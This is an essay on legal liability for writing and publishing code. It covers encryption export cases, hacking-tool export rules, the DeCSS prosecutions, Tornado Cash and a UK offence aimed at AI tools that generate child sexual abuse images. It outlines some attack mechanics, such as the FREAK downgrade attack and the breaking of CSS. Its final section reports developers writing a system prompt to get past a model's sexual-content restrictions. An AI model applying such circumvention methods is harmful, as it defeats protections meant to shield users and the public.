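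Government lawyers argued that source code differs from a recipe because it can control a machine directly. Fletcher replied that source code does nothing until someone compiles it, and that "one drop" of functionality could not cancel the protection that speech otherwise has. She added that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not give officials power over speech. But her ruling covered only source code as cryptographers used it, and she did not decide whether object code was protected. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that most people use encryption code to protect their messages and very few use it to express anything. He would have required Bernstein to show how the rules harmed his own speech. Judge Bright voted with Fletcher but saw some merit in the dissent and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

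A government could have answered Fletcher's procedural objections, which made up much of her reasoning, by writing new rules with clear criteria, firm deadlines and a right to go to court. Judges might then have found other faults with the rules.

The panel's opinion stood for less than five months. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit appeals court voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. Its order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrew the panel's opinion, so the opinion no longer had force as precedent. The rehearing never happened, because the Commerce Department issued its new rules in January 2000 and the court sent the case back to the lower court.

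According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, which reproduces part of the docket, Bernstein filed a new complaint against the revised rules in January 2002. Patel ruled for the government on 8 July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning that he could not show an injury for the court to remedy. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein and let him post his code, but the court records do not support this. The claim may come from a letter of February 2000 in which, Grimmett reports, the Commerce Department told Bernstein that the new rules allowed him to post his source code.

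Bernstein lost in 2003 largely because the government promised to leave him alone. His press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), quotes a Justice Department lawyer assuring the court that regulators did not want an e-mail from researchers at a conference every time they changed an algorithm. Judge Patel relied on such assurances and said Bernstein could return if he faced a "concrete threat of enforcement". The longest court challenge to the encryption rules therefore ended without a final judgment on whether they were constitutional.

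### Junger's course website

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, and wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show students how computers work. In June 1997 he asked the Commerce Department to classify his material. Officials told him four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export a chapter of his printed textbook that contained encryption code, but not an electronic copy if it included any of those four programs. He sued without applying for a licence, and in 1998 a trial judge ruled against him, finding that source code was "inherently functional".

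The Sixth Circuit, an appeals court, reversed that decision on 4 April 2000. Its opinion, *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000), compares source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that what the code can do matters later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. The government must then show that the harms are real and that the restriction will reduce them. That would be hard to show for a rule against exporting something that foreigners already have. The judges did not apply this test themselves, but sent the case back for the trial court to consider the new rules.

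*Junger* is the only one of the three cases with an appeals ruling that still stands. The ruling binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, but only on the point that source code is protected speech, and it struck nothing down. Rozenshtein, who thinks this protection should not extend to model weights, repeats an objection that the legal scholar Orin Kerr made soon after the ruling. The judges had protected source code because it conveys ideas about programming. Kerr objected that, by the same logic, a padlock conveys ideas about padlocks, since the best way to learn how one works is to take it apart, and robbing a bank conveys ideas about bank robbery.

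Kerr's objection is good, but it is more damaging to the slogan "code is speech" than to Fletcher's narrower argument, which relied on evidence that cryptographers write source code for one another to read. Her opinion was withdrawn but has still been influential. Rozenshtein notes that other courts have cited it, including the one that decided the DeCSS case.

### How the controls came apart

The government loosened the rules for companies well before it did so for people who gave their software away. In return, it wanted companies to adopt key recovery, a design in which a third party keeps a spare key that investigators can obtain. When Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in late 1996, companies could export key-recovery products with keys of any length. They could export ordinary 56-bit products only if they promised to develop a recovery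 system within two years. The government could now use the licence to influence how companies designed their products, but it had no such influence over people like Zimmermann, who had no export sales to lose.

Key recovery was unpopular, and the government dropped the two-year promise in 1998. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a single technical review. Companies, privacy groups and internet advocates complained about the details, so the Commerce Department delayed the rules and widened them, particularly for source code. The Bureau of Export Administration published them as *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) on 14 January.

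Under the new rules, developers no longer needed permission to release publicly available source code that carried no fee for commercial use. They only had to send the government the web address or a copy of the code by the time of release, and did not have to wait for a review. They still could not knowingly send the code to a few embargoed countries, but posting it for anyone to download did not count as doing so. The notices gave officials a record of what was being released, so the system was closer to monitoring than to licensing.

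Where licences were still required, officials rarely refused them. In a 2002 court declaration, Bernstein cited government statistics of 341 applications for encryption items and five denials, alongside 241 notifications. The 1.5 per cent denial rate could mean that officials stopped only the worst cases, or that people who expected a refusal didn't apply. Either way, it suggests that by this stage the main burden on applicants was delay and paperwork.

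The notice requirement outlasted the lawsuit by nearly two decades. On 29 March 2021 the Commerce Department dropped it for public source code that uses standard encryption, as Sidley's *BIS Loosens Controls on Less Sensitive, Mass Market Encryption Items* (2021) explains. According to Jones Day's *Commerce Reduces Requirements Relating to Mass-Market Encryption Items and Publicly Available Software* (2021), the change did not cover non-standard cryptography, meaning proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved. A hobbyist who publishes the code for a messaging program therefore doesn't need to notify the government if it uses well-known ciphers, but may still need to if it uses a newly invented one.

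### Why the government gave way

Litigation probably explains why source code got such generous treatment in 2000, but it does much less to explain why Microsoft could sell strong encryption abroad. Bernstein's supporters often credit the courts, and the timing partly supports them. The Commerce Department freed public source code eight months after Fletcher's opinion, while the government was facing a rehearing it might lose, and the change removed the rule that Bernstein was attacking. But the general retreat had started in 1996, when Karn had just lost and no appeals court had ruled against the controls.

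Business pressure explains that better. Software companies argued that it was impractical to write a separate, weaker version for customers abroad, and that foreign competitors would win the customers who wanted stronger software. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, found that the controls had limited American companies' market share in 14 countries and had little or no effect in seven others. American companies were still keeping pace with overall foreign demand, although some small firms could not afford to make two versions.

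By June 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Both the State and Commerce Departments' rules let officials ignore such evidence when deciding on a licence, and Richey had refused to consider it. The foreign products seem to have mattered mostly because they made the companies' complaints more convincing, particularly in Congress. A bill to remove most of the controls had 258 cosponsors in the House of Representatives, well over half the members. Two of the five committees that considered it rewrote it to keep strict controls, and the administration opposed it, so it might never have become law. Still, the administration announced its September 1999 reforms before the House had decided which version to debate, possibly to avoid losing control of the policy.

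### What the controls achieved

Export controls weakened the encryption that many people used. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered a version with 128-bit encryption to Americans and a 40-bit version to the rest of the world. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, decoded a message protected by the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two larger computers. An agency with specialised equipment could have done it much faster, so the rules probably kept much foreign traffic readable for several years. The amount of useful intelligence this produced is secret, so nobody outside government can say whether it justified the controls.

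Some of the harm came much later. Web servers had to support weak "export-grade" encryption as well as the strong kind to communicate with foreign browsers, and many kept the old code long after the law had changed. In 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK that exploited this code. An attacker between a browser and a server could alter the browser's connection request to specify export-grade encryption, and a bug in many browsers made them accept the weak key that the server sent back. Breaking that key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing power. Many servers used the same weak key for long periods, so an attacker who broke it once could go on reading or changing the traffic. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

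Two related attacks, Logjam and DROWN, followed within a year. All three came 15 years after the government abandoned the policy, and they affected ordinary Americans, whom the export rules had never restricted.

The export controls were far less effective against lone developers than against companies. A company with foreign sales, shareholders and lawyers will usually ship a product with weaker encryption rather than risk prosecution. Zimmermann had none of these, and users copied PGP from one another, which left the State Department with no exporter to license. Licensing constrained academics such as Bernstein and Junger more, who asked officials whether the rules covered their work before publishing it.

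### Licensing tools for breaking in

Governments returned to the idea in 2013, this time for hacking tools, through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Members of this group of countries agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which each controls under its own law. Journalists and activists had found European surveillance software on the devices of dissidents in Bahrain, Ethiopia and elsewhere, and several governments wanted to regulate its sale.

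That December the members agreed to define "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside, as an exploit does.

The drafters listed the equipment and software used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the "technology" needed to develop it, which in export law means technical information such as instructions or know-how. The list therefore covered both a spyware company's control server and an explanation of how to write a new exploit. The drafters left out intrusion software itself because listing it would have made every infected laptop a controlled export when its owner crossed a border.

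The European Union adopted the controls at the end of 2014. The US Commerce Department published its draft in May 2015, and it was stricter than many researchers had expected. The draft would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Officials would normally have refused licences for products that included or supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker, or rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence.

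The draft drew more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. Researchers pointed out that they routinely send foreign software makers the kind of information it controlled, because getting a flaw fixed often requires explaining how to exploit it. Waiting weeks for a licence would leave users exposed. Since disclosure to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, a security team in California might have needed a licence to share such information with a foreign colleague. Google warned that it could need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. Companies that sell testing tools had the same worry, because their products have to deliver exploits.

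Export rules generally do not cover information that anyone can read, so publishing an exploit would have remained legal, but a researcher who explained it privately to a foreign company might have needed permission. Officials said they did not intend to regulate ordinary vulnerability research, but the rule would have favoured immediate publication over coordinated disclosure, although most governments want the reverse. Other countries' versions of the rule had already done some damage. In 2015 HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal difficulty of taking exploits out of Japan.

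The Commerce Department abandoned the draft that summer, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to renegotiate. Its delegation included security researchers from outside government, which was unusual for arms-control talks. In December 2017 the members agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response, so researchers could explain a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, and companies under attack could share information with those helping them. The members also exempted software limited to installing updates with the owner's permission, and narrowed the wording about operating intrusion software to "command and control" of it.

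The United States adopted its own rule nearly four years later. The Commerce Department issued it in October 2021, and it took effect the following March. A licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets Americans send the listed tools to most countries without applying for a licence. They still need one for government customers in many countries, including China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, and for many private customers in China and Russia. Disclosing vulnerabilities to private parties in those two countries is exempt. The exception is also unavailable to a seller who knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use a tool on someone's system without permission. These conditions make the rule much narrower than the old encryption entry, which required a licence based only on what a program could do.

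Narrower rules can still fail if the licensing authority is lenient. In July 2015, intruders leaked internal files from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, that included evidence of sales to Sudan and Ethiopia. The company held a general export licence from the Italian government at the time, and Italy revoked it the next year. Officials had this power over the company because it had a registered office and a list of customers. A lone developer who posts an exploit toolkit on a public website needs no licence under the American rule, so officials would have none to revoke.

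## Prosecuting authors and ordering code taken down

If the law requires no licence, a prosecutor who wants to punish a program's author needs another offence, and ordinary criminal law is hard to apply. Suppose a programmer posts a tool and a stranger uses it to empty someone's bank account. The stranger committed the theft, so prosecutors would have to charge the programmer with helping. They generally have to prove an act, such as supplying the tool, and a state of mind, usually knowledge of the crime and an intention to help with it. They also have to prove that somebody used the tool to commit the crime or at least tried to.

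Prosecutors can often prove who published a program, because many developers use names that investigators can trace. Proving that a thief used that program is harder, since the thief may have used any of several similar tools. The developer's state of mind is usually the hardest to prove when anyone can download the software, because the developer may never have heard of the thief. Legislatures have therefore created offences that a developer can commit before anybody misuses the program. Some of these depend mainly on what the developer intended, and others on what the tool is for.

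### Intent or the tool itself

Section 3A of the British Computer Misuse Act can apply to any program, so a case depends mainly on what the maker intended or the supplier believed. Under official guidance, prosecutors should consider evidence of this such as whether the author built the program solely for hacking, whether it is sold through legitimate channels and how many people already use it lawfully. These factors favour the makers of established security products over a lone developer whose new tool has no sales record or lawful users yet.

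The American Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits supplying a tool for getting round copyright locks if its maker designed it primarily for that purpose, if it has little other commercial use, or if the supplier markets it for that purpose. An author who hopes that people will use the tool lawfully can still break this rule. A research exemption now protects some people who get round a lock, but not people who distribute tools for doing so.

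The Act's criminal penalties apply only to someone who breaks the ban wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A hobbyist who gives a program away can therefore be sued but will seldom be prosecuted, which helps explain why the American DeCSS cases were private lawsuits.

Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, in force since August 2007, punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit such an offence. Security researchers objected that a password cracker's purpose depends on its user. The developer of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, abandoned the project in Germany because of the law.

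In May 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear complaints against section 202c, but its explanation of the law reassured many researchers. The section covers a program only if its author wrote or modified it with the intention that someone use it for these crimes, and there must be some outward sign of that intention. It is not enough that the program would be useful to a criminal.

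| Law | What the tool must be | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| US DMCA, criminal penalties | Designed, mainly useful or marketed for getting round a copyright lock | Wilful, and for commercial or financial gain | 5 years for a first offence |
| UK section 3A | Any program or data | Intent that someone use it for hacking; for suppliers, belief that this is likely is enough | 2 years |
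| German section 202c | A program whose purpose is data spying or interception | Intent to prepare such an offence | 2 years |

None of these laws requires proof that anyone has used the tool to cause harm, but they put different people at risk. Under a rule about intent, a careful criminal can avoid writing anything incriminating, while an honest researcher who makes reckless jokes may leave suspicious messages. Under a rule about tools, the program itself is most of the evidence, but the author's good reasons are little defence. Courts in Norway and the United States judged DeCSS under very different rules and reached opposite results.

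### How DeCSS unlocked a film

The Oslo first instance court's *Jon Johansen Court Decision* (2003) describes how studios protected DVDs with an encryption system called CSS. A title key scrambled the film, a disc key scrambled the title key, and about 400 player keys each scrambled the disc key. A player with any one of the 400 could recover the disc key, then the title key, and play the film. Manufacturers got player keys from a licensing body, the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), by promising to keep them secret.

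No licensed player existed for Linux, a free operating system. Many Linux programmers publish their source code, and publishing a player's code would have exposed the key. Jon Johansen, who was 15, said he wanted to help build a Linux player. In September 1999 he obtained decryption code from a person he knew online as "the nomad", who had extracted it from a player made by Xing, which had left its key almost unprotected. Another programmer, Derek Fawcus, had written code that let a DVD drive and a player recognise each other. Johansen combined the two and added a simple graphical interface. On 6 October he released the result, a Windows program that copied a film to the user's hard disk with the encryption removed, so the user could play or copy it like any other file.

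Johansen uploaded the source code by mistake on the same day and quickly deleted it. He was afraid that DVD CCA would find the Xing key in it and withdraw that key, which would have disabled DeCSS. But a programmer named Brian Demsky already had a copy, and by 9 October he had worked out about 400 player keys. An anonymous poster released the source code again on 25 October. A third programmer, Frank Stevenson, then wrote a program that needed no player keys and could break the encryption in less than a second, so by the end of 1999 withdrawing keys was useless.

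CSS was weak partly because of export controls on encryption. In *The Norwegian DVD case* (2003), the Borgarting Appellate Court noted that the 40-bit export limit was in force when the industry agreed on the system. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. However, Stevenson showed that CSS gave only 16 bits of effective protection, or 65,536 possibilities, and the export rules do not explain that further loss.

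### The case against Johansen

On 4 January 2000, DVD CCA and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the large Hollywood studios, reported Johansen to Økokrim, Norway's prosecution service for economic crime. Investigators searched his home that month. *Norway v. Johansen case*, a timeline by EFF, an American digital-rights group that supported him, dates the charge to January 2002.

Norway had no specific law on digital copying tools, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Oslo Court OKs Personal Copying of DVDs*. Økokrim relied instead on section 145(2) of the Criminal Code, which punishes anyone who gains unauthorised access to stored data by breaking a protection "or in a similar way". The section was originally a rule against opening other people's letters and breaking into their locked boxes. Prosecutors asked for a suspended sentence of 90 days, confiscation of Johansen's computer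 and payment of costs. He faced a maximum of two years, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

An assistant judge and two technical experts unanimously acquitted Johansen on 7 January 2003. They held that section 145(2) depends on whether a person is entitled to the data, however they reach it. Someone who buys a legal DVD is entitled to watch the film, so unlocking it with an unapproved player is not unauthorised access. Johansen said he had bought the two films he used DeCSS on, and prosecutors could not prove that he had used it on a pirated disc.

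Økokrim also accused Johansen of helping other people gain unauthorised access. The charge of helping with a completed crime failed because Økokrim's own investigator knew of no one who had used DeCSS on an illegally acquired film, which left only attempted assistance. Norwegian law does not normally hold people responsible for what others do with goods that have a lawful use. But Johansen's purpose mattered, because in 1996 the Supreme Court had convicted a seller of otherwise legal goods after finding that the way he organised his business showed he was supplying illegal distillers.

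The evidence about Johansen's purpose was mixed. He wrote DeCSS for Windows, preferred another free operating system to Linux and still had no Linux on his computers in late October 1999. He wanted the program to be easy for "the average joe". In chat logs from that September, he called the members of his discussion channel "criminals" and predicted that they would copy DVDs once disc burners got cheaper. The judges found such remarks hard to interpret and acquitted him because the prosecution had not proved a criminal purpose beyond reasonable doubt. They added that anyone who distributes something with both lawful and unlawful uses knows that people may misuse it, and that this knowledge alone is not a crime.

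Økokrim appealed, and on 22 December 2003 a panel of three judges and four lay members, two of them experts in information technology, unanimously acquitted Johansen again. The panel was more sympathetic than the trial court. It held that Norwegian copyright law let buyers copy a DVD for private use, particularly because scratches can ruin a disc, and that small print on the cover could not take this right away. It also accepted that Johansen had wanted to contribute to a Linux player, and read the chat logs as evidence that he disliked piracy. Both courts had a long record of his private conversations as a teenager, more than most prosecutors will get, and they still disagreed about what he had wanted.

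Prosecutors also argued that the nomad had worked from an illegal copy of the Xing player. The panel remarked that Økokrim could fairly easily have had the German police question him. It added that, in any case, Johansen did not learn that the copy might be illegal until a month after he released DeCSS.

The ruling rested partly on the panel's view that copying had not been a serious threat in 1999, because sending an uncompressed film over an ISDN telephone line took about 12 days and a DVD burner cost around $2,500. This was a fair way to judge Johansen's intent but a poor way to estimate the harm the program might eventually do, because connections became faster and DeCSS was still available.

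Økokrim did not take the case to the Supreme Court. Its four-year prosecution had led to no punishment and, if anything, Norwegians had learned from it that they could use the program. Norway amended its copyright law in 2005 to prohibit circumvention tools, which gave later prosecutors an offence that would have fitted DeCSS much better.

### Corley and the order against linking

American studios could already sue under a law of that kind. In January 2000 eight of them sued Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, who had posted DeCSS the previous November with an article about how its authors had cracked CSS. Corley said a journalist has to show the evidence. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, ordered him to remove the program. Corley removed it but kept links to other sites that had it and urged more people to post copies. In August Kaplan prohibited the links as well, and in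 November 2001 the Second Circuit Court of Appeals (2001) upheld both orders in an opinion by Newman.

The judges accepted that DeCSS was speech but found that the order targeted what the program did in a computer, regardless of what a reader might learn from it. They compared the order to a ban on skeleton keys that can open jail cells, which would be valid even if some keys carried slogans. A restriction of this kind must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The judges thought protecting copyrighted films was clearly such an interest, and Corley had not proposed a narrower order that would prevent instant worldwide distribution.

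This is a persuasive reason to restrict the program but a less persuasive one for this particular order. Hundreds of sites had posted DeCSS by the end of 1999, so stopping one site from posting it did not prevent worldwide distribution either. The court left that sort of policy judgement to Congress.

The arguments that helped Johansen in Oslo did not help Corley. Kaplan dismissed the plan for a Linux player as irrelevant, because the statute depends on what a tool is designed to do. The appeals court added that permission to watch a film does not include permission to decrypt it. Kaplan also had only indirect evidence that DeCSS had led to piracy. He reasoned that many people will bypass a lock if they can, so people will certainly use a program that defeats one once it is online.

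The order against linking was harder to justify, since a link also tells the reader where something is. Kaplan worried that a strict rule would make website owners afraid to link to any page that might contain DeCSS. He therefore required clear and convincing evidence that the person linking knew the program was on the linked page, knew that offering it was unlawful, and kept the link in order to spread it. Corley wanted the court to also require intent to cause harm, and compared his links to a newspaper printing the addresses of bookshops that sell obscene material. The appeals judges disagreed, reasoning that a court can close a bookshop before many customers arrive, but a link gives people everywhere immediate access. Hilden (2001), in *The Dubious Logic of Prohibiting Journalists from Posting or Even Linking*, criticised the outcome for its effect on the press.

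### Bunner and the secret that no longer existed

DVD CCA had sued separately in California on 27 December 1999, naming the operator of every site with DeCSS that it could identify. It argued that the program contained its trade secrets. One defendant, Andrew Bunner, was a part-time Linux user who had read about DeCSS on Slashdot, a news site for programmers, and reposted it. In January 2000 the trial judge ordered the defendants to stop publishing DeCSS. He reasoned that if posting a secret online destroyed its legal protection, people who took secrets would have every reason to post them as quickly and widely as possible.

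An appeals court overturned the order as a prior restraint. The California Supreme Court reinstated it in 2003, holding that such an order could be constitutional if trade-secret law justified it, and sent the case back. The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) found that trade-secret law did not justify the order because the information was no longer secret.

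In November 1999 the studios' lawyers sent 66 letters demanding that websites and their hosts remove DeCSS or links to it, and about 25 of the sites came down. By the time DVD CCA sued, it had counted at least 118 web pages with the program or a link to it, in 11 American states and 11 countries. About 93 of those pages were still up. Nobody could show when Bunner had posted his copy, so the program might already have been common knowledge by then. The court also refused to treat people who repeat widely known information as wrongdoers merely because they have heard that somebody obtained it improperly.

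The judges were uncomfortable with the result because they agreed with an earlier opinion that an anonymous or penniless person could permanently destroy a valuable secret and leave nobody to pay for it. Their ruling rewards fast copying, as the trial judge had feared, although the person who first took a secret may still owe damages. A court acting in the first week of October could perhaps have done more, but by late December the disclosure DVD CCA wanted to prevent had already happened.

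### What the injunctions achieved

The lawsuits probably made DeCSS more widely available. Programmers angered by the California case campaigned to copy the code as widely as possible before trial. They handed out disks and printed leaflets at the courthouse, put parts of the program on T-shirts, and held contests for new ways to distribute it. David Touretzky, a computer scientist who testified for Corley, maintained an online gallery of programs that did the same job as DeCSS and descriptions of the method, including one written as a long series of haiku.

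Corley, whom the orders named, complied with them. They may also have deterred an unknowable number of other people from posting DeCSS. But anyone who wanted the program could still find it, and French developers later distributed a free library that unlocks DVDs and became a standard addition to Linux video players.

The same statute was much more effective against businesses. In 2004 a federal judge barred 321 Studios from selling its DVD-copying software, and the company closed within months. In 2009 Marilyn Hall Patel, the judge who had ruled for Bernstein on encryption, barred RealNetworks from selling a similar product. Ordinary shops therefore had little copying software to sell, while people with some technical confidence could get it for free. Encryption export rules had a similar result, as companies obeyed them and PGP spread anyway.

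### Sklyarov and ElcomSoft

Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer at the Moscow company ElcomSoft, helped write a program that removed restrictions from Adobe's e-books. Buyers could use it to make a backup or have a book read aloud, but they could also make unlimited copies. ElcomSoft sold the program online, including to Americans. FBI agents arrested Sklyarov in Las Vegas in July 2001, after he gave a talk on weaknesses in e-book security at a hacker conference.

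Prosecutors charged Sklyarov and ElcomSoft under the DMCA with trafficking in a circumvention tool for gain, and with conspiracy. They argued that the program's main function was to remove Adobe's protection, that the defendants sold it, and that it did not matter whether any customer had infringed a copyright. Adobe had reported the program to the FBI, but within a week of Sklyarov's arrest, after protests by programmers, it called for his release. He spent about three weeks in jail and several more months in the United States before prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if he testified.

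ElcomSoft went on trial alone. It argued that its program was legal in Russia and that it had not meant to break American law, and in December 2002 a jury acquitted it of every charge. Jurors had to decide whether the violation was wilful, so the case was decided on intent even though the statute was mainly about tools. EFF (2003) linked this acquittal with Johansen's and hoped that the two would discourage charges in cases without copyright infringement.

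The arrest had already led several foreign researchers to say they would avoid American conferences. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* also describes Edward Felten, a professor who broke a protection system for digital music and was threatened with liability if he presented his findings. Neither man was convicted, but both incidents gave researchers a reason to keep quiet about flaws.

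### Marcus Hutchins

In May 2017 Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped the spread of the WannaCry ransomware by registering a web address that the program checked before it attacked. FBI agents arrested him in Las Vegas that August for helping to create Kronos, a program that steals banking passwords from infected computers. He had written much of it years earlier, as a teenager, and a partner had sold it on criminal forums.

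Hutchins had written Kronos for a partner who he knew would sell it to criminals, and it had no plausible lawful use, so the case did not depend on what unknown downloaders might do. The charges included conspiracy to commit computer fraud and breaches of a wiretapping law that bans advertising devices designed mainly for secret interception. His lawyers objected that a program is not a "device", but the judge let the charges stand.

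Hutchins pleaded guilty in April 2019 to two counts, each with a maximum sentence of five years. In July the judge sentenced him to the few days he had already spent in custody and a year of supervised release, crediting him for turning to defensive work before his arrest. He was more useful to the public out of prison, as were Mirai's creators, who avoided prison by helping the FBI.

Hutchins's sentence for Kronos was lenient, but he had also spent almost two years on bail in the United States, unable to go home. Young malware authors thinking of giving it up might have noticed that his good work did not prevent his arrest.

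### Roman Storm and Tornado Cash

Roman Storm co-founded Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. Transactions on the Ethereum network are public, so anyone can follow money from one account to another. Tornado Cash users pay a fixed amount into a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new account. To withdraw, they supply a mathematical proof that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which. Programs on the network called smart contracts handle the money automatically, and the founders eventually gave up their power to change the central ones. People use the service both for ordinary financial privacy and for laundering stolen funds.

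In 2022 the US Treasury prohibited Americans from using Tornado Cash, partly because North Korean hackers had used it. An appeals court ruled in November 2024 that smart contracts nobody can change are not "property" that the Treasury can sanction. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. The criminal case against Storm continued because prosecutors had charged him over his own conduct.

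Prosecutors accused Storm of conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money transmitting business. They said that, beyond publishing code, he and his partners ran a website and other services around the smart contracts, profited from them, and kept going after learning that criminals were moving large sums. The defence replied that Storm never held users' money and could not stop anyone from using the contracts.

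In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash, of the money transmitting conspiracy but could not agree on the other two charges. The conviction carries up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group that supports Storm. The government asked to retry the two unresolved charges. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that they carry up to 40 years in total. Judge Katherine Polk Failla heard arguments in April 2026 on Storm's request for an acquittal but had still not ruled when she set the retrial for 26 April 2027.

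Storm's lawyers have also cited a recent Supreme Court ruling that Cox, an internet provider, was not responsible for providing a service that some customers used to pirate music. That was a civil copyright case, and the comparison depends on how much Storm did beyond supplying a service.

Storm says the government is pursuing him to set an example. In Becker's model, deterrence depends on what other developers expect to happen to them, and his case leaves that unclear. The jury split, the Treasury has withdrawn its sanctions, and the only conviction is for running a business without a licence. Another developer could conclude that publishing privacy software is risky, or that the risk comes only from running a service around it.

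### The Justice Department's policy on writing code

In an April 2025 memo, the Justice Department told prosecutors to stop charging cryptocurrency mixers for "the acts of their end users" or for unwitting breaches of regulations. DL News points out that a footnote left the guidance unchanged for business owners who knowingly handle criminal money, as prosecutors accused Storm of doing. His trial went ahead in July.

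Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's Criminal Division, spoke to an industry audience. The Block's *'Writing code without ill intent is not a crime'* (2025), whose headline quotes the speech, called the policy a significant departure. Galeotti also said in *Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks* that the department would continue to prosecute people who knowingly commit fraud, money laundering or sanctions evasion, or who help others do so.

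One part of the law under which the jury had convicted Storm covers transmitting money that the defendant knows to be criminal. Galeotti also said that the department would not use even this part against the developer of truly decentralised software that only automates transactions between users, if no third party has custody and control of their assets. A law-firm commentary, Fintech and Digital Assets' *DOJ Official Addresses DeFi Platform Developer Liability Under Money Transmission Statute* (2025), notes that the department could still bring charges under other laws if it found ill intent.

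The policy protects developers less than its slogan suggests. Three months after the speech, a federal judge sentenced the two developers of Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin-mixing program, to five and four years in prison. Their software never took custody of users' money either, but they had pleaded guilty to knowingly transmitting criminal proceeds, and one had written in a private message that mixing was money laundering for bitcoin. The policy offers more protection to someone who only publishes a program and has no dealings with its users. But it is only a statement about how prosecutors will use their discretion, and a later administration could withdraw it without asking Congress. Crypto Valley Journal reports that members of both parties introduced a bill in February 2026 to protect developers from criminal prosecution, which would be harder to reverse if it became law.

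The department has not published an equivalent assurance for people who write AI software. On 3 December 2026 it announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI (Department of Justice, 2026). In the memo, the department promises to prosecute misconduct under existing laws. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department also disclaims any role as a general regulator of the technology. It is sensible to ask a company for internal controls and compliance staff, but they mean very little to a hobbyist with a modified model. The closest thing to a policy on lone authors is still the 2025 speech, which was written with cryptocurrency in mind.

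### A British offence for AI image generators

In February 2025 the British government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which included an offence aimed directly at AI tools. Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "child sexual abuse image-generator" would carry a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers anything, including a program or a model, made or adapted for creating such images. Britain already punishes people who make or possess the images. The new offence would also apply to a person who prepares the model, and prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone had generated an image.

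This rule applies to the tool, but it avoids much of the difficulty with exploits and DeCSS because a model specially adapted for this purpose has no lawful use to protect. A general image model made for ordinary pictures would not fall within the definition merely because it could produce illegal ones. Hard cases are more likely with models adapted for legal pornography, where prosecutors would need to show what the adaptation was for from the training data, the advertising or the developer's messages.

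The bill created a problem for people who want to prevent abuse, because testing whether a model will produce these images may involve generating one, which is itself a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests under set conditions. The bill was still in the House of Lords at the end of that year. The proposed defence would not protect a well-intentioned independent researcher who ran the same test without official approval. That restriction seems reasonable for this material, since a general exception for self-described researchers would be easy to abuse.

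### Alien Chat and the authorship of a prompt

Chinese prosecutors have used an ordinary obscenity law against the developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app. The app launched in 2023 and let users talk to fictional characters. It had more than 100,000 registered users, about 24,000 of whom paid, before police shut it down in 2024. In September 2025 a Shanghai district court convicted its two main developers of producing obscene material for profit, and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months.

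The developers had not trained the underlying model. The case against them centred on the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before any user types a message. The court found that the developers had written these instructions to get past the model's restrictions on sexual content, and that the resulting conversations were obscene. On this theory, the person who writes the prompt *produces* the text, even though a user asks for it and a model generates it. The studios that sued Corley did not have to prove anything similar about DeCSS, because the DMCA prohibits supplying the tool regardless of what its users do with it.

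The defendants appealed. They argued that they had wanted to make the characters more lifelike and emotionally engaging, and had not intended to produce pornography. Their lawyers also emphasised that the conversations were private and that users had steered them.

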